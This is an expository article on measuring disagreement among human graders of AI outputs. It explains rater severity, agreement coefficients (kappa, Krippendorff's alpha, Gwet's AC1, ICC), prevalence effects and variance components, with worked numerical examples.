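# Disagreement among human graders of AI outputs: measuring it, combining ratings and merging categories

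## What graders are asked to do and why their ratings differ

Human grading is a common way to find out how an AI system behaves. Developers, academics and outside auditors give people a sample of the system's outputs with written instructions, then turn their judgements into a figure such as "share of responses judged harmful". That figure depends on the graders as well as the system, though readers tend to attribute it to the system alone. Two evaluations of the same outputs can produce quite different figures because different people graded them.

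### From a response to a percentage

Raters are people who grade items, and an item is usually one AI response or one conversation. A rating is one rater's judgement of one item. Raters use a rubric, which defines what to look for and provides either a numbered scale or a set of categories. Several raters normally grade at least some of the same items. The people running the evaluation then combine each item's ratings into a single value, called its label, and count the labels.

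Scales and questions vary a good deal between studies. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 participants rated each model response on a five-point harm scale, and the researchers gave refusals their own level, 0, to distinguish them from harmless answers. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) studied DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, such as whether it could facilitate serious harm or incited hatred against a group. Any "yes" was a reason to treat the conversation as unsafe.

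The last step is turning the ratings into a figure, and researchers can do this in different ways. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, pairs of raters disagreed on 143 of 525 responses. The harm rate was 17.5% among the responses they agreed on, and 23.6% overall after a fifth rater settled the disagreements.

The choice of rater can matter a lot. In a hypothetical example, raters A, B and C grade four responses for harm, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

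| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Response 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Response 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Response 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Share rated 3 or more | 25% | 50% | 100% | |

If a rating of 3 or more counts as harmful, A rates a quarter of the system's responses as harmful, B rates half and C rates all of them. In a real dataset, DICES-350, trust and safety experts judged 50% of the conversations unsafe, while 104 crowd raters, by majority vote, judged 24% unsafe (summed from the cells of Wang and colleagues' comparison).

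Some of the disagreement comes from the cut-off between harmless and harmful ratings. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which followed harm ratings across eight model releases, found that when raters differed, they most often differed by one step. If one rater gives a 2 and another gives a 3, that one step means the first has rated the response harmless and the second has rated it harmful.

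Moving the cut-off to 4 changes the shares to 0%, 50% and 50%. B and C now have the same total, but B's comes from responses 3 and 4 and C's from responses 2 and 3. A matching total is therefore weak evidence that raters agree. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports a second annotation of 400 items from a well-known safety dataset. The two rounds gave similar totals of 162 and 170 harmful items, but agreement on individual items was only moderate.

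### Where the disagreement comes from

C rates every response higher than A does, by 2, 3, 2 and 1 points. Rater severity is a tendency to grade all items higher or lower than other raters do. Papers differ on which direction counts as severe. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026), a severe rater gives lower quality scores. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), which concerns hate speech, a severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful. Here, a severe rater gives higher harm ratings, so C is the most severe of the three.

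The four raters in DisaBench also judged how harmful the prompts were. Their ratings put the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99), but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, so they disagreed almost entirely about where on the scale to put the harms.

Raters can also read a category or a criterion differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded the same 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts after a 90-minute calibration session. They used the same written rubric, with scales where 5 was best. One criterion was whether the response was clear about the AI's limits. The first psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4 on this criterion, and the third gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that they differed because the third wanted the system to state outright that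 it was an AI and not a professional, whereas the first was content if it did not pose as therapy and pointed the user to professional help.

Graders also disagree about where one category ends and another begins. In *Code Red!* (2025), three researchers sorted model responses by harmfulness, and some of their disagreement was over how helpful a response must be to count as a harmless answer rather than a refusal. The amount of disagreement can vary widely between categories. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three human raters labelled the same collection of test conversations and failed to be unanimous 301 times per 1,000 for non-violent crime and 23 times per 1,000 for hate speech. One recurring cause was that raters chose a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without applying the definition they were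 given.

A tighter rubric can improve agreement among graders and still produce misleading ratings. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a case in which researchers defined television violence so strictly that their coders agreed very well, but the definition put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same class as an action crime series.

Raters also disagree about particular items. Rater B scores response 4 two points below response 2, while C scores it two points above. Adjusting for each rater's overall severity cannot reconcile them. The disagreement that remains after this adjustment is called rater-by-item interaction. Some of it is sincere and may follow from who the raters are. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" instead of "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that at most one of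 the views can be right.

The same person may also judge the same thing differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 34 of 46 (74%) where they had first called one response "much better" and 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small and concerns preference, not harm, but the result fits *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), which reports that people's labels for hate speech were rarely consistent over time. Most projects never check for this, but *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) argues that they should measure each rater's agreement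 with themselves as well as agreement between raters.

Finally, some ratings are careless. The raters in *Code Red!* sometimes missed a brief warning inside a long answer and graded the answer as if it had none. In DICES-350, 19 of the 123 crowd raters were flagged as possibly unreliable because they worked through many conversations implausibly fast, called too many of them nonsensical, or gave the same answers every time ("straightlining"). Such flags need a human check. The third psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues gave a 2 to 332 of 360 responses on the criterion about the AI's limits. On that criterion alone, this would look very much like straightlining, but the psychiatrist was applying a considered standard that almost no response met.

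### The additive model

A simple model makes it possible to keep some of these sources apart:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + remainder

or, for item *i* and rater *j*,

$$x_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

The overall mean μ of the twelve ratings in the table is 3. An item effect is the item's mean minus μ, which gives −1, 0, +1 and 0 for responses 1 to 4. A rater effect, the model's measure of severity, is the rater's mean minus μ, which gives −1 for A, 0 for B and +1 for C. The remainder is the actual rating minus the sum of μ and the two effects. For C on response 2, the model predicts 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 and C gave 5, so the remainder is +1. The other nonzero remainders are −1 for B on response 2, +1 for B on response 4 and −1 for C on response 4. The remaining eight are zero.

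The three raters differ by a steady gap in severity and by a dispute between B and C over two responses. The differences that severity doesn't explain can have a mixture of causes. C's extra point on response 2 could reflect a lasting view of that response, or a different reading of the rubric that matters for this response and not for the others. It could equally reflect C's mood that afternoon, or a slip. Raters' habits in using the scale also contribute. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe raters who keep to the middle of the scale, which pulls their high ratings down and their low ones up. That pattern can't be represented by a single number per rater.

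With one rating per rater per item, no calculation can separate these explanations. A second rating of the same item by the same rater can rule some of them out as unlikely. If C gives response 2 a 5 again next week, without remembering the first rating, a slip or a passing mood is an unlikely explanation, but C may still be reading the rubric differently from the other raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from a colleague who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Detecting this requires asking the raters or comparing how groups of raters treat several related questions.

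The rater effect can also mix severity with differences in how raters interpret the criteria. If a rater reads a criterion strictly, as the third psychiatrist did, and it applies to nearly every item, all of that rater's scores will fall by a similar amount and the model will count this as severity. A person's severity may also vary. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimated it for 15 people who had graded machine-written summaries, the same person's severity differed from one summarising system to another, though some of those estimates rest on few ratings. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) raises a related objection to more elaborate statistical models of raters, many of which assume that severity stays the same for everything a person rates and does not depend on the order of rating. Both assumptions would be false for a rater who became tired or alarmed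 partway through.

### What averages out

The reason for separating the rater effect from the remainder is that they behave differently as the evaluation grows. Suppose rater C grades *n* items. C's average rating is

$$\bar{x}_C = \mu + \bar{a} + b_C + \bar{e}_C$$

where the bars denote averages over the *n* items. If the remainders are random errors, independent of one another and as often positive as negative, they largely cancel. With a standard deviation of 1 point for a single rating, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*: half a point for 4 items, a tenth of a point for 100 and a hundredth for 10,000. C's severity is +1 in every term of the sum, so it is still +1 at the end. An evaluator who relies on C alone and keeps adding items will get an ever more precise estimate of what C thinks.

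Using more raters reduces this error, because lenient and severe raters partly offset one another. In the table they offset exactly, but only because the effects are measured from the average of A, B and C. If all three are stricter than most people the evaluator could have hired, the evaluator could not tell from the twelve numbers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish see a particular danger in AI work, where raters are often fewer and less trained than those who mark large school examinations, so a few unusual raters have more influence.

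The assumption that the remainder cancels may also be wrong. If C is always harsher on medical advice and half the test items are medical advice, adding more items of the same kind preserves the bias. Inconsistent raters may also err in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people judge the harmfulness of prompts, not model responses. The majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. I would expect much smaller shifts in the means if the inconsistency were symmetric noise.

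### Crossed and nested designs

Whether severity distorts a comparison depends on who grades what. In a crossed design, every rater grades every item, as in the table, in DICES-350, and in the psychiatrists' study. In a nested design, different raters grade different sets of items, or different models.

Suppose responses 1 and 2 came from model X, and responses 3 and 4 from model Y. With the full table, Y looks more harmful, with a mean of 3.5 against 2.5 for X. The raters differ about the size of the gap (A puts it at 1 point, B at 2 and C at 0), but each rater's severity affects both models' means equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Now suppose that C had graded only X and A only Y. The means would be 4 for X and 2.5 for Y, reversing the ranking. Of the 2.5-point change in the gap, 2 points come from the difference in severity between C and A, and the other half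 point from C's unusually high rating of response 2. Grading more responses this way would not fix the problem, because the data alone still could not show whether X was more harmful or C was stricter.

Having every rater grade every item is expensive, so many evaluations have raters overlap on only some items. For *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of what AI agents do in simulated public-service work, seven raters received 50 runs each, and the researchers assigned 60 of the runs to two raters, rotating through all 21 possible pairs. The summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed had less regular overlap, and many had only one rating, but the raters shared enough of them for the researchers to estimate each rater's severity. The overlaps need to connect all the raters, because two ratings per item are little use for estimating severity if one group grades only items that nobody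 outside the group has graded.

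## Measuring agreement: kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

When several raters have graded the same items, an evaluator can summarize their agreement in one number. Statisticians have proposed dozens of formulas for this, and two popular ones can give 0.37 and 0.93 for the same ratings.

### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same rating. With more raters, it is usually the share of rater pairs that agree, counted across all items. In the small table of raters A, B and C, if a rating of 3 or more counts as harmful, A and B agree on three of the four responses, A and C on one, and B and C on two. That makes 6 agreeing pairs out of 12, or 50%.

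People can agree a good deal without looking at the items. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* describes two people who label images by rolling a die, and answer "yes, guitar" only on a six. They agree 72% of the time (5/6 × 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/6). Chance-corrected coefficients therefore compare the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

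$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance gives a negative number. The coefficients differ mainly in their definition of chance.

**Cohen's kappa** is for two raters and unordered (nominal) categories. If $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items that each rater puts in category *k*, then

$$p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

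A calls 25% of the responses harmful and B calls 50% harmful, so $p_e$ = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The formula assumes that the items are independent, that the raters work without consulting each other, and that every item belongs in exactly one category. A weighted version for ordered scales gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

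**Fleiss' kappa** allows more than two raters, and different people may grade different items as long as each item gets the same number of ratings. Here $p_o$ is the average share of agreeing pairs, and $p_e = \sum_k \pi_k^2$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of all ratings in category *k*. Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, an older coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that Scott's formula assumes both raters use each category at the same rate as each other, while Cohen's lets their rates differ. For A and B, Scott's pi is 0.47, compared with 0.50 for Cohen's kappa. For all three raters, $p_o$ is 0.50 and 7 of the 12 ratings are "harmful", so $p_e$ is 0.514 and Fleiss' kappa is −0.03, which is slightly worse than chance.

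**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average difference between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average difference between ratings paired without regard to item. The evaluator chooses what counts as a difference. For nominal categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For interval scales, where equal steps mean equal amounts, the difference is the squared gap between the two numbers. For ordinal scales, where only the order has meaning, the difference between ranks *c* and *k* depends on how many ratings fall between them:

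$$\delta_{ck}^2 = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

where $n_g$ is the number of ratings at rank *g*. Alpha also copes with gaps in the data. An item with *m* ratings contributes all its pairs, each with weight 1/(*m* − 1), and an item with only one rating drops out. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers and 12 items, in which 7 of the 48 possible ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the values are nominal, 0.82 if ordinal and 0.85 if interval. It rises because three quarters of the mismatches are between neighbouring values.

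**Gwet's AC1**, by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the same $\pi_k$ as Fleiss' kappa but a different idea of chance. With *K* categories,

$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1 - \pi_k)$$

With two categories, this chance term is at most 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as ratings concentrate in one category, whereas kappa's chance term grows towards 1.

### The intraclass correlation

For numerical ratings, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. It follows from the additive model. If the item effects, rater effects and remainders have variances $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the two ICCs for a single rater are

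$$ICC_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2} \qquad ICC_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The intraclass correlation has a consistency form and an agreement form, and only the agreement form is lower when some raters are more severe than others. If one rater gives four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, consistency is a perfect 1 and agreement is 0.77. Consistency is enough for comparing models if every rater grades every model's responses, because each rater's severity then affects all the models equally. An evaluator who applies a fixed cut-off, or who gives different raters different models, needs the agreement form. Both forms treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

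Papers don't always make clear which form of the ICC they use, and this can lead to odd conclusions. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to rate 200 film-recommendation dialogues on 18 qualities, such as accuracy and rapport. They first fitted a model with no rater effect, which counts differences in raters' severity as error, and got an ICC of 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities. With a rater effect in the model, the ICC ranged from 0.12 to 0.30, and ordinal alpha ranged from 0.14 to 0.28. They conclude that differences in severity had hidden the agreement, and that alpha, like their second model, disregards such differences.

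That explanation is doubtful. Their second formula still has the rater variance in the denominator, so the two ICCs should be roughly equal. Severity also affects alpha, because score differences caused by a rater's strictness count as disagreement. A fault in fitting the simpler model seems a more likely cause of the zeros.

| | Raters | Kind of rating | Missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any number | Nominal | Allowed, if computed over pairs |
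| Cohen's kappa | Two | Nominal (ordinal if weighted) | Both must rate the item |
| Fleiss' kappa | Same number for each item | Nominal | Not allowed |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Nominal, ordinal or numerical | Allowed |
| Gwet's AC1 | Any number | Nominal (a variant, AC2, is for ordinal) | Allowed in its general form |
| ICC | Any number | Numerical | Allowed, with a suitable model |

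### When harm is rare

Most responses from a well-behaved AI system are harmless, which strongly affects chance-corrected coefficients. Suppose two raters grade the same 100 responses in each of two evaluations and agree on 94 both times. In the first evaluation, harm is rare, and each rater flags 5 responses, including 2 that both flag. In the second, harm is common, and each rater flags 50, including 47 that both flag.

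| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 2 | 47 |
| Only one flags | 3 + 3 | 3 + 3 |
| Neither flags | 92 | 47 |
| Observed agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Chance agreement (kappa) | 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.035 / 0.095 = 0.37 | 0.44 / 0.5 = 0.88 |
| Chance agreement (AC1) | 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| AC1 | 0.845 / 0.905 = 0.93 | 0.44 / 0.5 = 0.88 |

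Krippendorff's alpha gives almost the same values as kappa, 0.37 and 0.88.

Weighted kappa can be negative even when annotators usually agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators gave the same score for the form of a summary 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. Just fourteen summaries could produce these figures if one annotator marked down two of them, the other marked down a different one, and all the remaining scores were the same. Chance agreement would then be 0.81, slightly above the observed 0.79, which makes kappa negative.

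Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives every item the same rating, because observed and chance agreement are then equal. Rater C, who rated everything harmful, therefore has a kappa of 0 with both A and B. The same thing happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where two annotators checked the output of a system for tracking AI harms through social media and found most of it correct. The paper attributes the low kappas to this skew and cites high AC1 and percent agreement as evidence of strong reliability. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), in which language models did the grading, more cautiously reports percent agreement alongside kappa and alpha, because skewed labels are common in safety evaluation and can make kappa and alpha low or unstable.

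Critics see this as a defect in kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls it a paradox and reports Gwet's explanation that kappa estimates chance agreement incorrectly. The argument for AC1 is that raters seldom guess. Two people who both pass an obviously harmless response have recognised it as harmless, however common such responses are, so it is misleading to attribute most of their agreement to chance. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* supports this argument with diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, but the lowest kappa was 0.57, for a pair whose AC1 was 0.76.

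Defenders of kappa reply that it is low because the raters have shown little ability to pick out the same harmful responses. Of the 8 responses that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only 2. Almost anyone who usually answers "harmless" would have agreed with them on most of the other 92. AC1 can be high even when raters show no such ability. If two people each flag 5% of responses at random, kappa is 0 on average, but AC1 is about 0.90. If one rater flags 5 responses and another marks all 100 harmless without reading them, AC1 is 0.95, higher than the 0.93 for the original two raters.

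Suppose that each rater catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Kappa is then 0.76 if half the responses are harmful and 0.33 if 2% are, so the critics are right that kappa isn't a fixed property of the raters. But the labels are also worse when harm is rare. If 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful, a rater flags 18 of them and about 29 harmless ones, so most of the flags are wrong. If 500 are harmful, 97% of the flags are right. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* reaches a compatible conclusion from epidemiology. It relates kappa to how far classification errors distort a measured association, and finds that kappa can sometimes indicate validity as well as reliability.

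In an evaluation meant to detect rare harms, then, a low kappa is a useful warning, and a high AC1 can hide the problem. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings, which is easier to understand. Agreement on harmful responses is twice the number of responses that both raters flagged, divided by the total number of flags from the two raters. In the rare-harm example that is 4/10, or 40%, and agreement on harmless responses is 184/190, or 97%. Most readers will learn more from these two percentages than from either coefficient.

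The ICC has a related weakness. If nearly all items get the same score, the item variance in the numerator is small, and a few mismatches can outweigh it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had two language models score messages from group discussions on seven aspects of quality. For respect towards the groups affected by a policy, the models gave identical scores to 92.6% of 7,925 messages, but the ICC for absolute agreement was only 0.29. For how well a message justified its position, they gave identical scores to fewer messages (76.2%), but the ICC was higher, at 0.81. Li and colleagues attribute the low ICC for respect to most messages having the same score.

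They also compared one model's scores with the consensus of three human raters on 89 messages. On respect, the scores were identical for 73.0% of messages, but the ICC was 0.04. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think that the model and the humans singled out the same messages. An ICC this low could result from poor rating or from items that are too similar. Adding more unusual items to the reliability check would help to distinguish the two, though the resulting ICC would describe the enriched sample and not the evaluation's normal mix.

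### Cut-offs

Papers often describe coefficients in words. The best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. Müller and colleagues use a different scale for ICCs, on which 0.50 to 0.75 is "moderate", and cite an alpha of 0.67 as the standard minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. A value of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, "moderate" on the ICC scale and below the minimum for alpha.

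The labels for one coefficient also don't apply to another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable and that Landis and Koch's scale is unsuitable for AC1. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of three people reading medical scans, nevertheless counts 0.80 as excellent for both. On Landis and Koch's scale, the same ratings in the rare-harm example would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

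A bigger problem is that these scales ignore what the labels are for. In the rare-harm example, kappa is 0.37 and both raters put the harm rate at 5%. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the rate is nearer 5% than 30%, the raters' disagreement about individual responses may not matter much. But if the developer wants a list of responses to fix, it matters a great deal, because each rater's list omits three of the five responses on the other's. Even a kappa of 0.9 may be too low if the few remaining disagreements are all about the most dangerous responses.

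Unofficial Google Data Science gives no universal threshold for the ICC, and notes that acceptable values are often much lower for subjective tasks than for concrete ones. It suggests, at a minimum, rejecting a set of ratings if differences between raters account for more of the variance than differences between items.

### Agreement is not validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and validity is whether it measures the right thing. Ratings are reliable but not valid when graders share an error. If two graders both overlook a brief warning, as some did in *Code Red!*, their agreement raises every coefficient.

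Unofficial Google Data Science describes a real case in which people judged whether advertisements broke Google's policies. Experts provided the reference labels, and two groups of generalists labelled the same advertisements, one with the existing tools and one with new ones. The group with the existing tools had higher kappa and ICC than the experts, but it flagged too many advertisements. With the new tools, the generalists agreed less with one another but their combined labels were much closer to the experts' labels, so choosing between the tools on agreement alone would have meant keeping the worse ones.

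The analysis relied on cross-replication reliability, which measures agreement between two groups instead of within one:

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o(X,Y)}{d_e(X,Y)}$$

Here $d_o$ is the average disagreement between a rater from group X and a rater from group Y on the same item, and $d_e$ is the average disagreement when their ratings may come from any items. Dividing $\kappa_x$ by the square roots of both groups' internal reliabilities estimates how closely the groups' combined opinions correspond. If Y is a group of experts, the comparison is a check on validity, but only to the extent that the experts are right.

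Reliability can also mislead developers who use ratings to improve a system. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast how much human-rated quality would rise if a developer favoured outputs that a single rater or a language model scored highly. Forecasts based on reliability alone were less accurate than forecasts that also used the relation between those scores and other people's ratings. One reason is that a scorer's errors may depend on quality. A scorer that overrates poor outputs and underrates good ones will be a worse guide than the reliability figure suggests.

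Most researchers treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for validity. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues dispute that it is necessary in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*. They argue that two raters can classify an ambiguous text differently without either being wrong. An evaluator who tightens the rubric until everyone agrees on such a text may be discarding a legitimate reading. A low coefficient is a reason to look at the disputed items before deciding that the raters need more training.

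### What to report

A reader needs to know which coefficient the evaluators used, including the form of ICC or the difference function for alpha, and how precise the estimate is. The 95% confidence interval for kappa, calculated with the large-sample formula of Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, runs from about −0.03 to 0.77 in the rare-harm example and from 0.79 to 0.97 in the common-harm example. The rare-harm interval is so wide because kappa depends on very few responses there. If both raters had flagged 3 of the same responses instead of 2, kappa would have been 0.58, and if they had flagged only 1 in common, it would have been 0.16.

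Gwet's *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* shows that the variance formula researchers commonly use for Fleiss' kappa is invalid for confidence intervals. Packages such as SPSS have included this formula, so the intervals they report can be wrong. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws items at random with replacement, keeps all the ratings of each item together, recalculates the coefficient, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the interval. It reflects only the uncertainty from sampling items, so with two or three raters it does not show how the result might change with different raters.

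Studies should report category frequencies alongside the coefficient. *The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* (1988) argues against reporting kappa alone, because its value depends on how common the condition is. For two raters and two categories, the full table has only four numbers, and readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer from it.

The report should also state how many raters there were, how many items had more than one rating, how the evaluators chose those items, and how many items each pair of raters shared. In *Read and Ignore*, for example, there were only about three double-rated runs per pair of raters. Those runs could support one pooled coefficient but not a separate kappa for each pair. For the rare-harm example, two sentences would be enough: "Two raters each graded all 100 responses; both flagged 2, each flagged 3 that the other did not,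 and neither flagged the remaining 92. Cohen's kappa was 0.37 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.77)."

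## Estimating how much of the variance comes from raters

A low agreement coefficient doesn't show why raters disagree. The Fleiss' kappa of −0.03 for raters A, B and C could come from C's strictness, from disputes about particular responses, or from both. An evaluator can correct C's scores for severity, but needs more raters or a clearer rubric to address disputes about particular responses. Variance components separate these sources. Each component is the part of the variance in ratings that comes from one source, such as items or raters.

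### Working the table by hand

In the additive model of the small table, the item effects are −1, 0, +1 and 0, the rater effects are −1, 0 and +1, and four of the twelve remainders are +1 or −1, with the rest 0. A two-way analysis of variance squares these terms and adds up each kind over all twelve ratings. Each item effect applies to three ratings, so the sum of squares for items is 3 × (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) = 6. Each rater effect applies to four ratings, so the sum for raters is 4 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 8. The four nonzero remainders add 4. The total is 18, which equals the sum of the squared deviations of the twelve ratings from 3.

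Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of effects that are free to vary, gives a mean square.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 6 | 3 | 2 | $\sigma_e^2 + 3\sigma_a^2$ |
| Raters | 8 | 2 | 4 | $\sigma_e^2 + 4\sigma_b^2$ |
| Remainder | 4 | 6 | 0.667 | $\sigma_e^2$ |

The last column shows what each mean square would average over many repetitions of the study. The remainder variance $\sigma_e^2$ appears in every row because averaging over a few ratings doesn't remove the remainder completely. C's mean is a point above the overall mean partly because C is strict and partly because of chance in four particular ratings. Solving the three equations gives the components:

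$$\sigma_e^2 = 0.667 \qquad \sigma_a^2 = \frac{2 - 0.667}{3} = 0.444 \qquad \sigma_b^2 = \frac{4 - 0.667}{4} = 0.833$$

The total is 1.944. Items account for 23% of it, raters for 43% and the remainder for 34%. The two intraclass correlations follow directly:

$$ICC_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{0.444}{0.444 + 0.833 + 0.667} = 0.23 \qquad ICC_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{0.444}{0.444 + 0.667} = 0.40$$

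Expressed as standard deviations, the components are 0.67 points on the harm scale for items, 0.91 for raters and 0.82 for the remainder. Scores vary more with who grades a response than with which of the four responses is graded.

This method can produce a negative estimate of the rater variance. That would have happened here if the raters' mean square had fallen below 0.667, as it could have if their means had been almost identical. Researchers usually report a negative estimate as zero, so a published zero means only that the data showed no detectable differences in severity.

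### Why three raters are not enough

The 43% for raters is very uncertain. Repeating the calculation with one rater left out at a time gives a rater variance of 0.17 without A, 1.92 without B and 0.42 without C. The estimate therefore varies more than tenfold depending on which rater is left out.

If severity follows a normal distribution and the remainder variance is treated as known, the standard formula with three raters (two degrees of freedom) gives a 95% interval for $\sigma_b^2$ of about 0.10 to 39. Allowing for uncertainty in the remainder extends the lower end to zero. The upper limit corresponds to a standard deviation of more than 6 points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5, so the data place no useful upper limit on how much raters differ.

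Adding responses does little to fix this, because the estimate of how much raters in general vary would still be based on only three people. The next table assumes an estimated standard deviation of 1 point and unlimited items, so that each rater's severity is known exactly.

| Number of raters | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
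| 12 | 0.71 to 1.7 |
| 29 | 0.79 to 1.35 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 |

An evaluator with three raters can describe those three accurately, which is enough to correct their scores. Claims about raters in general, such as a forecast of how much the results would change with a different team, are less reliable.

### More than two sources of variance

An evaluation usually has more structure than a list of items. Several models may answer the same prompts, and several raters may grade every answer. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends the analysis of variance to designs like this. It calls each source of error a facet and gives a variance component to every facet and every combination of facets. For models *m*, prompts *p* and raters *r*, the variance of a single rating is

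$$\sigma^2(x) = \sigma_m^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_{mp}^2 + \sigma_{mr}^2 + \sigma_{pr}^2 + \sigma_{mpr,e}^2$$

The term $\sigma_{mp}^2$ is large if some models handle particular prompts unusually badly. The term $\sigma_{mr}^2$ is large if some raters are harsher on particular models, and $\sigma_{pr}^2$ is large if some raters object to every response to particular prompts. The last term combines the three-way interaction with random error, because the two cannot be separated when each rater rates each response only once.

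Published variance components for human raters are easier to find in educational testing than in AI safety. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) analysed texts by 30 students of Chinese, who each wrote two stories and two email replies. Two trained human raters gave every text an overall score from 0 to 6.

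| Component | Stories | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.286 | 0.504 |
| Tasks | 0.090 | 0.103 |
| Raters | 0.091 | 0.096 |
| Student by task | 0.093 | 0.297 |
| Student by rater | 0.059 | 0.054 |
| Task by rater | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Student by task by rater, plus error | 0.068 | 0.088 |

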